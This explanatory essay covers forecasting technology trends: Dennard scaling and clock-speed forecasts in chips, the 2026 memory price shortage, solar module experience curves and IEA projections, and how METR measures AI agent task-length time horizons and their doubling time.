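In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why chips could hold more transistors without getting hotter. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains it in detail. A transistor is a switch, and the voltage on its gate turns it on or off. Under Dennard scaling, every dimension and voltage shrinks by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 in each manufacturing generation.

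Each transistor then takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the same chip. Its capacitance C, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt, falls to 1/κ of what it was, and so do the voltage V and the current I. The time it takes to switch is proportional to CV/I:

delay = (1/κ)(1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

The transistor can therefore switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy it uses each time is proportional to CV²:

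energy per switch = (1/κ)(1/κ)² = 1/κ³

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink by a factor of κ, each switch uses 1/κ³ of the former energy, or about 36% if κ is 1.4. The transistor also switches κ times as often, so its power falls to (1/κ³) × κ, or 1/κ², of the former level. Because κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit area stays the same. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

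Voltage matters most because the energy is proportional to its square. The table compares one generation of shrinking with and without a drop in voltage, assuming the transistors switch 1.4 times as fast in both cases.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
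| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

At a fixed voltage, the heat from each square millimetre of a chip doubles every generation, or rises by a factor of 1.4 if designers leave the clock speed unchanged. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without falling voltages, because chips would eventually have melted. The argument is persuasive for chips whose transistors all switch faster every generation, but designers later found that they could keep adding transistors if they gave up most of the gains in speed.

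### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds this threshold, so designers who lowered the supply voltage also had to lower the threshold to maintain speed. But a transistor that is off still leaks some current, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The National Research Council estimates that this leakage increases about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold.

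Threshold voltages were historically around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000. The spread of the electrons' energies depends on temperature, not transistor size, so finer manufacturing could not remove the problem.

This limit was hard to foresee from data on chip power because leakage, though it had been growing exponentially for years, started from a level so low that it made no visible difference. Leakage began to constrain designs at the 130-nanometre generation. By the 90-nanometre generation, which the 2001 roadmap placed in 2004, it affected the power of the whole chip. Designers then largely stopped lowering both voltages.

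Chips were already running hot by this time, partly because clock speeds had risen faster than Dennard's rules implied. Designers had shortened each tick of the clock by splitting the processor's work into smaller steps. According to the National Research Council, one tick lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Kahng attributed about half of the growth in clock speed to these shorter steps and half to faster transistors, and put the practical limit for a processor core at about 14 to 16 gate delays per tick. Shorter steps could therefore add little more speed, just as heat began to limit the gains from faster transistors. The fans and heat sinks of ordinary computers can remove at most about 130 watts from a chip.

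### Clock speed forecasts, too low and then too high

Within twelve years, Intel's forecasters made one clock-speed prediction that was too low and another that was too high. In 1989 they extended 20 years of trends and predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 0.25 gigahertz (GHz, billions of ticks per second). That year's Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz. In a later talk, Gelsinger admitted that Intel had clearly underestimated the gains, since clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, doubling every 21 months. In the same talk, he predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

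| Forecast | For the year | Clock speed forecast | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 2001 roadmap | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz, by an unusually fast IBM chip |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | under 4 GHz for Intel's chips |
| 2001 roadmap | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 5 GHz for Intel's fastest in 2020 |

The 2001 roadmap already projected slower growth than the old trend, with clock speed doubling about every three years until 2010 and about every five after that. But its plan for transistors had the supply voltage of fast processors falling from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 190 millivolts to 3. The planners accepted a thousandfold rise in leakage in return. They also raised their forecast for 2005 from 4.15 GHz in the 1999 roadmap to 5.17 GHz, according to the industry website Design & Reuse. The fastest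 Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz.

Gelsinger devoted much of the talk to the heat problem. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that, if designers carried on as before, chips would reach the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. Gelsinger concluded that "business as usual" would not work and recommended putting several processors on one chip, as the industry later did. The clock speed forecast still depended on engineers overcoming the heat limit, as they had often overcome limits before.

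The talk's other forecast for 2010 was a processor with a billion transistors, but Intel was selling processors with over two billion that year. The forecaster, using one company's data in a single talk, was too cautious about transistor counts and at least five times too high on another part of Moore's law.

### More transistors, but not faster ones

The National Research Council found that the speed at which a single processor ran standard test programs rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004. At that rate, speed doubled about every 20 months. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (sixth edition, 2017) puts annual growth at 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% after that, a rate at which speed takes 20 years to double.

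Chip makers used their additional transistors to put more processor cores on each chip. This saves energy because a core's power consumption rises faster than its performance. In Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73, after adjusting for better manufacturing. By that relation, a core with half the performance needs only 30% of the power. Two such cores together match the original core's performance using 60% of its power, and three deliver 50% more performance using 90%.

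Extra cores speed up only work that a programmer can divide between them. Training an AI model can largely be divided this way, which helped the computing power used for training keep growing after improvements in single processors had slowed. Extra cores don't speed up a program whose steps must run one after another. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* noted that a cheap Intel processor from 2020 ran at 3.6 to 4.3 GHz, close to the specifications of a high-end one from 2012.

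### One law, four answers

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025, about two years after the 3-nanometre version it uses for comparison. TSMC says the new chips have over 15% more transistors per unit area, and either run 10 to 15% faster on the same power or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. A generation of Dennard scaling doubled density, raised speed by 40% and cut energy per switch by 64% all at once, whereas designers now have to choose between the speed and energy gains.

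**Density.** TSMC's 15% gain, if repeated every two years, would double density every ten years. But one generation is too little to establish a rate, and the figure is for a chip that mixes logic with memory and analog circuits, which shrink less. Transistor counts have grown faster. A chip with a billion transistors in 2010 would have 128 billion in 2024 if the count doubled every two years, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion. But part of the growth in the count now comes from using more silicon, since each piece is close to the largest that manufacturers can print and Nvidia joins the two to reach the 208 billion it advertises.

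**Speed.** Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, still short of what the 2001 roadmap had for 2007.

**Energy efficiency.** Under Dennard scaling, the number of operations per joule doubled about every 18 months, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling*. The formulas give 16 months, because the energy per switch falls to 1/κ³ of its previous value every two years. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy falls only to 1/κ and the doubling time becomes four years. TSMC's 25 to 30% corresponds to a doubling every four to five years. Energy efficiency is improving much more slowly than before 2005, but it has not stalled as clock speed has.

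**Cost per transistor** comes closest to what Moore plotted in 1965, and it is the hardest to check. Moore reported in 1975 that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold since integrated circuits appeared, halving about every 15 to 18 months. For the newest generation, a 15% gain in density lowers the cost per transistor only if a finished wafer, the silicon disk from which chips are cut, costs less than 15% more. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and some press estimates of the increase in 2025 were above 15% while others were below.

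### The effort behind each doubling

Growing complexity threatened the trend long before heat did. Without better tools, a chip with twice as many transistors took twice as many engineers to design. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) estimates that this would have stopped the growth in the early 1980s, at about 150,000 transistors per device, if software had not taken over much of the design work. The demands on that software kept rising. One set of targets for low-power chips in the 2001 roadmap called for each designer's output to grow from 1.2 million logic transistors a year in 2001 to 117 million in 2016, doubling about every 2.3 years.

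*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates the total research effort behind the doubling of transistor counts. The economists divided semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014, keeping up the doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Since the pace of doubling had stayed roughly constant, they concluded that each researcher's contribution to it had fallen by nearly 7% a year.

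The main objection is that firms also spent research money on new kinds of processor, design software and lower power consumption, which a measure that counts only transistors leaves out. Accounting for this work would surely lower the figure of 18, but the increase would disappear only if the share of research devoted to packing in more transistors had fallen to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level. That seems unlikely in an industry whose roadmaps were organized around line widths.

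Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, doubling about every ten years, while the number of transistors doubled every two. Anyone who extended the transistor trend was therefore relying on research budgets to keep growing, although a plot of transistors against time does not show those budgets.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices had fallen for decades, but in 2026 they rose sharply. The market research firm IDC, in a December forecast summarized in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI data centres. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for both DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, the flash memory that stores its files.

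For 2026, IDC forecasts a 28.7% increase in what the average smartphone costs. A further increase of 16.5% would bring the average to $682 in 2027, when IDC expects companies to sell 953 million phones, about 314 million fewer than in 2025. PC prices rose about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), and IDC expects them to be 34.8% higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier.

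Some of the rise in the average price comes from people buying fewer cheap phones. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its figures imply an average price of about $455 in 2025. If the 314 million lost sales were all phones costing, say, $150 each, the average would rise to about $555 even if every remaining phone kept its old price. That would account for a little under half of the expected increase.

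Memory prices can rise without the technology getting worse. A factory can get as many bits out of a wafer as it did before the shortage and sell them for far more, because new factories take years to build. Gangwar reports that IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and that some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

A forecaster using only prices could easily mistake the shortage for a lasting change in the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, a shortage that doubles the price of memory also doubles the forecast for every later year. If prices return to the old line once new factories open, those forecasts will be too high. Data on bits per wafer and the cost of processing a wafer would show whether the technology itself had slowed. If memory follows Wright's law, the high prices may speed up later progress by paying for new factories.

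## Solar cells: steady costs, interrupted prices and forecasts that were too low

The memory shortage of 2026 is still under way, so nobody can yet tell whether prices will return to their old trend. Solar panels have had two similar shortages, and both are over. Solar power is also a well-known case of the opposite mistake, in which forecasters expected growth to level off but it continued for years.

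### The experience curve for solar modules

A solar module is a finished panel of connected cells, priced per watt of output in full sunlight. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price per watt fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, that is a 2,330-fold fall, with the price halving every 5.1 years on average. Since 1980 it has fallen more slowly, by about 10% a year, halving roughly every seven years.

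Between 1979 and 2010, the price of solar modules fell about 20% each time cumulative production doubled, according to *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*. The rate depends on which price survey a forecaster uses. Nemet (2006), in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions*, compared the two most comprehensive surveys and got 26% per doubling from one and 17% from the other.

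That difference has a large effect on forecasts. In 2001 modules cost $3.68 a watt in 2002 dollars, and Nemet took $0.30, about a twelfth of that, as the price at which they could compete with conventional power. If the price falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, it takes about 11 doublings to reach $0.30. If production grows 15% a year, each doubling takes five years and the price gets there in about 2057. Nemet's own calculation, also with 15% growth, gave 2039 for the survey with the faster learning rate and 2067 for the other.

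Production growth matters even more than the learning rate. The market was growing by over 40% a year when Nemet wrote. At 40%, a doubling takes 2.1 years instead of five, and the projected date for reaching $0.30 moves from 2057 to 2024. The price fell below $0.30 before 2020.

### The silicon shortage of 2004 to 2009

Most solar cells are made of purified silicon, called polysilicon. For a long time the solar industry used silicon left over from chip making, as Inside Climate News' *Polysilicon Price Plunge Provides a Ray of Hope for Solar Industry* explains. In 2004 Germany greatly increased its subsidies for solar power, and demand for panels surged. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reported that silicon producers could not keep up. The price of a kilogram rose from $25 in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, which halted the fall in panel prices.

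Silicon reached $400 a kilogram in 2007 on the spot market, where buyers without long-term contracts shop, according to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008). By Nemet's figures, a module in 2001 contained 18 grams of silicon per watt. That silicon cost $0.45 per watt at $25 a kilogram, but at $400 it would have cost $7.20, about twice the 2001 price of the whole module. Panel makers survived because they mostly paid lower contract prices and were learning to cut thinner wafers.

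Suppose a shortage keeps the price flat for five years while cumulative production grows 40% a year. Cumulative production doubles about 2.4 times, so the old learning rate of 20% per doubling predicts a 42% fall in price that doesn't happen. A forecaster who fitted only those five years would estimate a learning rate of zero. The forecast would also look precise, because steady prices make the estimated volatility small.

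Now suppose the shortage ends and the price returns to the old curve over the next four years. It has to make up the 42% fall it missed, plus the further fall expected from four more years of growing production. In total it must fall by 62%, or 22% a year, about twice the usual rate. Someone who fitted a trend to only those four years would conclude that solar technology had started improving much faster, even though the underlying curve had not changed.

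Real module prices later fell below their earlier trend. By early 2009, as new silicon plants opened and a financial crisis reduced demand, polysilicon had fallen to $110 to $130 a kilogram, according to PV Tech's *Canadian Solar notes challenges to UMG suppliers as polysilicon prices fall*. If Nemet's 2001 module price had fallen 10% a year, it would have reached about $1.40 a watt in 2013, in 2013 dollars. The actual price was $0.82, about 40% lower.

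### Cost and price

Module makers did pay more for silicon during the shortage, but purifying a kilogram did not take ten times as much energy or labour as before, so most of the price increase must have been profit for silicon producers. As with memory chips in 2026, nobody could tell this from prices alone. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* notes that selling prices in 2008 and 2009 were distinctly above the historical curve, and that most industry observers blamed the shortage.

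Price can be a poor measure of cost in calmer periods as well. Nemet thought it plausible that profit margins had shrunk from 30–50% in the 1970s to almost nothing by 2001, as more firms entered the market. If so, some of the fall in price came from competition, and the measured learning rate was 3 to 5 percentage points too high.

The customers had also changed. In 1974, satellites accounted for 96% of the market, and their builders paid about 2.5 times as much per watt as buyers on the ground. By 1979, buyers on the ground made up 64% of the market. They could accept cheaper, less durable panels and were probably less willing to pay high prices. Nemet calculated that this shift alone lowered the average price by $22 a watt in those years. A forecaster who attributed the whole decline to technical progress would have overestimated progress in the 1980s, and Nemet reports that forecasters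 in the 1970s did expect faster progress than occurred.

### A second shortage and a glut

Silicon became scarce again in 2020. Module prices rose 18% between the start of 2021 and May, after falling 90% over the previous decade, according to Engineering News' *Solar power's decade of falling costs is thrown into reverse*. Glass also became more expensive. Argus Media quoted an industry figure as saying, "We are approaching the bottom of the solar cost curve".

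The market analyst Johannes Bernreuter interpreted the same prices differently. In Canary Media's *What's behind solar's polysilicon shortage*, he said that the huge new silicon plants companies had announced could bring oversupply back in 2023 or 2024. A glut followed, and PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production* later described producers cutting output to reduce their losses while large stocks of silicon remained unsold.

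| Date | Price of a kilogram of polysilicon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $24 | MIT Technology Review |
| 2007 | $400 (spot market) | MIT Technology Review |
| Early 2009 | $110–130 | PV Tech |
| May–June 2020 | 59 yuan, about $9 | Argus Media |
| March 2021, at its highest | 127 yuan, about $19 | Argus Media |
| Forecast for China through 2027 | hardly above $5 | PV Tech |

Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* explains why the cycle repeats. Producers invest when prices are high, but their plants open years later, often all at once. When the price starts to fall, they cannot abandon half-built plants without losing a lot of money, so capacity keeps growing and the price falls further. Then nobody invests until silicon runs short again, which Bernreuter thinks could happen by 2028.

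The period of Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast includes both the second shortage and the glut. They fitted their random walk to 33 yearly changes in module prices up to 2013, which gave the same 10% annual decline and volatility of 0.15 as the earlier worked example. Their formula gives a central forecast for 2025 of about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from $0.05 to about $1.25. They also gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

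In 2025, Chinese factories sold modules for export at roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is inside the band but less than a third of the central forecast. Under the model, prices that low had less than a one-in-ten chance. Because of the glut, this price probably overstates how far production costs have fallen. With tariffs, American buyers paid over twice as much, much closer to the central forecast.

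### Where the savings came from

Nemet also built a cost model with seven technical factors to find out what had made modules cheaper. For each year, the model estimates how much a change in each factor would have lowered the price. Some effects are simple arithmetic. For instance, if a panel of the same size and cost turns twice as much sunlight into electricity, the cost per watt halves.

The effect of factory size is harder to estimate. Nemet borrowed a relation from the chip industry, in which unit cost is proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.18. Between 1980 and 2001, the average solar factory's annual output grew 112-fold. Since 112^(−0.18) is 0.43, this growth alone would have cut the cost per watt by 57%. Over that period, the price fell from $25.30 to $3.68 a watt, and the table shows how much of the fall Nemet attributed to each factor.

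| Factor | Change, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall | Main cause, according to Nemet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size | 125 kW to 14 MW a year | 43% | Expected demand and willingness to take risks |
| Module efficiency | 8% to 13.5% | 30% | Research and development |
| Silicon price | $131 to $25 a kilogram | 12% | Progress in the chip industry |
| Wafer size | 48 to 180 cm² | 3% | Learning by doing |
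| Silicon used | 28 to 18 grams per watt | 3% | Learning by doing and borrowed technology |
| Yield of working units | 88% to 92% | 2% | Learning by doing |
| Share of cheaper multi-crystal wafers | 0 to 50% | 2% | A new process |
| Unexplained | | 5% | |

Learning by doing, the usual explanation for experience curves, mattered only for factors that accounted for about a tenth of the savings. Universities and government programmes, which manufactured almost nothing, set ten of the sixteen laboratory efficiency records after 1980. Firms also built large factories with little experience. The German company Q-Cells started with a 12-megawatt production line in 2001 and expanded to 50 megawatts within two years.

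Cumulative production tracked the price almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 on logarithmic scales, but a close fit is weak evidence of what causes the savings. Deployment may still have mattered, because companies built bigger factories when they expected to sell more panels. A subsidy could therefore lower costs even if nobody on the production line learned anything. But the savings from larger factories may not continue at the same rate, and the efficiency of ordinary silicon cells is limited to about 29%.

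Nemet used the same model to forecast prices. If the industry grew 11% a year, modules could reach $1.00 a watt in 2050 according to the model, compared with 2027 according to the experience curve. Even if the world installed 30 terawatts of solar by 2050, roughly a high estimate of total energy demand, the modeled price would fall no lower than $0.63 a watt.

Modules reached that price in about 2013, at $0.82 in 2013 dollars, or about $0.64 in 2002 dollars. Some makers were selling at a loss by then, but prices have since fallen much further. The experience curve was also too pessimistic, though by less. Moore correctly forecast the slowdown in chips by asking which sources of progress were running out. Nemet asked a similar question about solar, but the resulting forecast was far too cautious, partly because the scenarios assumed no further gains in silicon prices or yield and only one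 additional factory a year.

### The levelling-off that did not come

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the most widely used outlooks for solar power, and its older ones were much too low. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016. People now cite this record as a warning against expecting any exponential trend to flatten, including the one in AI.

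Farmer and Lafond cited a later IEA scenario with high renewable growth, in which solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar already supplied over 8% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Its output grew by 600 terawatt-hours that year to about 2,800. If output keeps growing by that amount each year, solar will reach 16% in the early 2030s, almost two decades ahead of the scenario.

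Extending the old growth trend also produced a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond found by simple extrapolation that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar output would have to more than double in two years to supply even 20% of electricity by then, which is a much smaller amount. In 2025 it grew by 27%. The extrapolation was too high, while the scenario Farmer and Lafond discussed in the same paragraph was too low.

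Evans and Viisainen (2024) explain in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the IEA presents its outlooks as scenarios, not forecasts. Each scenario shows where a given set of policies would lead. If governments later adopt stronger policies, solar can outgrow the scenario without the agency having made a mistake. This is a fair defence of any single outlook, but it is less convincing for a long series that missed in the same direction, since readers who plan power stations need to know what will probably happen.

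The defence is weaker still for costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared past cost projections with actual costs. The projections included those from the IEA and from integrated assessment models, which combine economy, energy and climate and inform the UN's climate reports. Even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation put solar costs well above what they turned out to be.

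A set of 2,905 projections covered the cost of installed solar systems from 2010 to 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, that reduced the cost of a system by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. The average projection for 2020 was therefore nearly four times the actual cost.

Way and colleagues think that limits built into the models were an important reason the forecasts were too low. Many of these models already contained an experience curve, so cheaper panels led to more installations, which made panels cheaper still. Modelled solar capacity may then grow faster than anyone could build it in reality. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar could grow and set floors below which its cost could never fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Way and colleagues know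 of no empirical evidence for such floors and left them out of their own forecasts.

### Forecasting cost without forecasting deployment

Way and colleagues used Wright's law in the form that Lafond and colleagues had tested, with error bands based on past volatility. They wrote three scenarios for solar's growth, rather than predicting how much the world would build, and forecast the range of costs in each. In the scenario where solar, wind and batteries kept growing almost as fast as before for another decade, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 was $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

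The range spans a factor of 20, but they still found it useful for decisions. They estimated about an 80% chance that this fast transition would cost less than keeping a fossil-fuel energy system, even without counting damage from climate change. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with costs that fall over time, as under Moore's law.

In hindcasts, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries stayed within the 95% bands. Way and colleagues also point to a published 2010 forecast that used Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020 and was far more accurate than any projection at the time from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

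The hindcasts had an advantage over those models because they used solar's actual growth, which the models had to project. But knowing the growth would not have been enough to get the cost right. Solar capacity grew roughly 18-fold between 2010 and 2020, a little over four doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, costs would have fallen about 9% a year. This is closer to the actual 15% than any of the 2,905 projections, but still too slow. Part of the difference may be due to prices catching up after the silicon shortage.

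The growth scenarios can already be compared with events, although it is too early to test a cost range for 2050. The energy supplied by solar grew an average of 44% a year over the three decades before Way and colleagues wrote. From 2022 to 2025 it slightly more than doubled, which is about 26% a year. That is much faster than in their scenario without a transition, where low-carbon energy grows very slowly, but it doesn't yet show whether the world is on their fast path or their slow one.

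### Cheap panels, slower growth

During the first silicon shortage, panel prices stopped falling while installations grew rapidly. In the mid-2020s, panels were cheaper than ever, but growth in new installations began to slow. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). China installed 368 gigawatts of that, the European Union 68.7, India 48.3 and the United States 43.1.

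Policy can quickly change how much solar capacity is installed, whatever panels cost. China accounts for 61% of new capacity, so its government's decisions can change the world total. When China changed its electricity market rules in 2025, installations dropped in the second half of the year, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Global solar* outlook. The IEA also cut its forecast for the United States by almost 40%, or around 140 gigawatts by 2030, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*.

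Grids are another constraint. Panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new one adds electricity when there is already plenty. Using more of it requires storage or long transmission lines, which don't get cheaper just because panels do. Nemet cited an argument that once solar supplies more than 5 to 10% of electricity, these costs become so large that the modules have to be a minor expense. Solar's average share of electricity worldwide is now within that range.

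The IEA expects yearly installations to stop growing. Its newest forecast averages 600 gigawatts a year over six years, almost exactly the amount installed in 2025. The table shows the agency's recent outlooks.

| IEA outlook | New solar capacity expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, for 2025 | nearly 600 GW | 605 GW |
| October 2025, for 2025–2030 | about 3,600 GW in total | not yet known |
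| World Energy Outlook 2025, current policies | 540 GW a year on average to 2035 | not yet known |
| November 2026, for 2026–2031 | 3,600 GW in total | not yet known |

The October figures come from pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), those for current policies from pv magazine, and the newest from a notice in PV Tech. The agency's record of forecasting too low is a reason to expect annual installations to grow rather than stay flat. But this time growth had already slowed before the newest forecast, and the agency can name particular policies and grid problems behind it. The World Energy Outlook's other main scenario is hardly more optimistic, with installations averaging 650 gigawatts a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

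If Wright's law holds, a plateau in installations would slow the fall in costs. Cumulative capacity reached about 2,800 gigawatts in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. Adding 540 gigawatts a year for ten years would bring it to 8,200, or about 1.6 doublings. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, modules would be 29% cheaper in 2035 than in 2025. They would be 32% cheaper if 650 gigawatts were added each year, and 41% cheaper if yearly installations kept growing by 12% a year. Extending the old time trend of 10% a year gives a fall of 63% regardless of how much capacity is installed.

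Solar could therefore provide the test that Lafond and colleagues lacked, if its production growth changes enough to separate the two laws. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress does not slow when deployment levels off, which would favour the time trend. But the answer may still be unclear in 2035. At 540 gigawatts a year, Wright's law implies a price about 1.9 times as high as the time trend does, a difference that falls within Farmer and Lafond's 95% band for solar ten years ahead, which extends about fourfold in each direction.

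## How METR measures task length and fits a doubling time

An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR estimates the time horizon from hundreds of trials, whereas a buyer can look up the price of a solar module and an engineer can count the transistors on a chip. METR then fits a trend to the estimates for successive agents.

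### The tasks and the people who timed them

For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The 97 tasks from HCAST are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between one minute and about 30 hours. The seven from RE-Bench are research engineering problems of eight hours each. The earliest language models fail at everything longer than a minute, so METR wrote 66 more tasks, called SWAA, that people finish in 1 to 30 seconds.

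| Time a person needs | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting its core for graphics chips |

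A program scores every task. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so for tasks with continuous scores, it sets a threshold at roughly the human level.

METR measured how long the HCAST tasks take using timings from contractors with about five years of relevant experience. The contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks. With the RE-Bench attempts included, the total was over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. METR estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks for which it had no successful timing.

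A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One of the study's main authors estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25% overall (METR, 2026). For RE-Bench, everyone instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

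### From successes and failures to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, running each model about eight times on each task. The longer a task took people, the more often the models failed. The logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the time a task takes people, the predicted chance of success is

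p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The regression finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that no single kind of task dominates the fit.

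The formula produces an S-curve like those that forecasters fit to a technology's progress, but it describes how one agent performs on tasks of different lengths. It is therefore not evidence about whether progress from one agent to the next will level off.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h · 4^(−1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had the longest horizon in the original study, at 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. This fourfold gap means that β is close to 1. At β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t), so an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at two-thirds of half-hour tasks, one-third of two-hour tasks and one-ninth of eight-hour tasks.

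Across all the models, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses this gap as a delay. If horizons double every seven months, agents will take 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

The 80% horizon is less informative than a separate measurement would be, because the curve has only two parameters to fit all of an agent's results. METR points out that an agent that improves at very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. Horizons at higher success rates are even less informative. With β at 1, the formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but METR thinks measuring it properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

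### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes new measurements.

Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

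A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

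### Fitting a line to the horizons

To get a doubling time, Kwa and colleagues fitted an ordinary log-linear trend to the horizons:

ln h = a + g · (release date)

The release date is the day the company announced the model, and g is the growth rate. For 2019 to early 2025, the fitted doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months. For the 80% horizons, it was 213 days.

The 95% confidence interval for the 212-day doubling time runs from 171 to 249 days. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues drew task families, tasks and individual attempts at random, with repeats, and refitted the horizons and the trend. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

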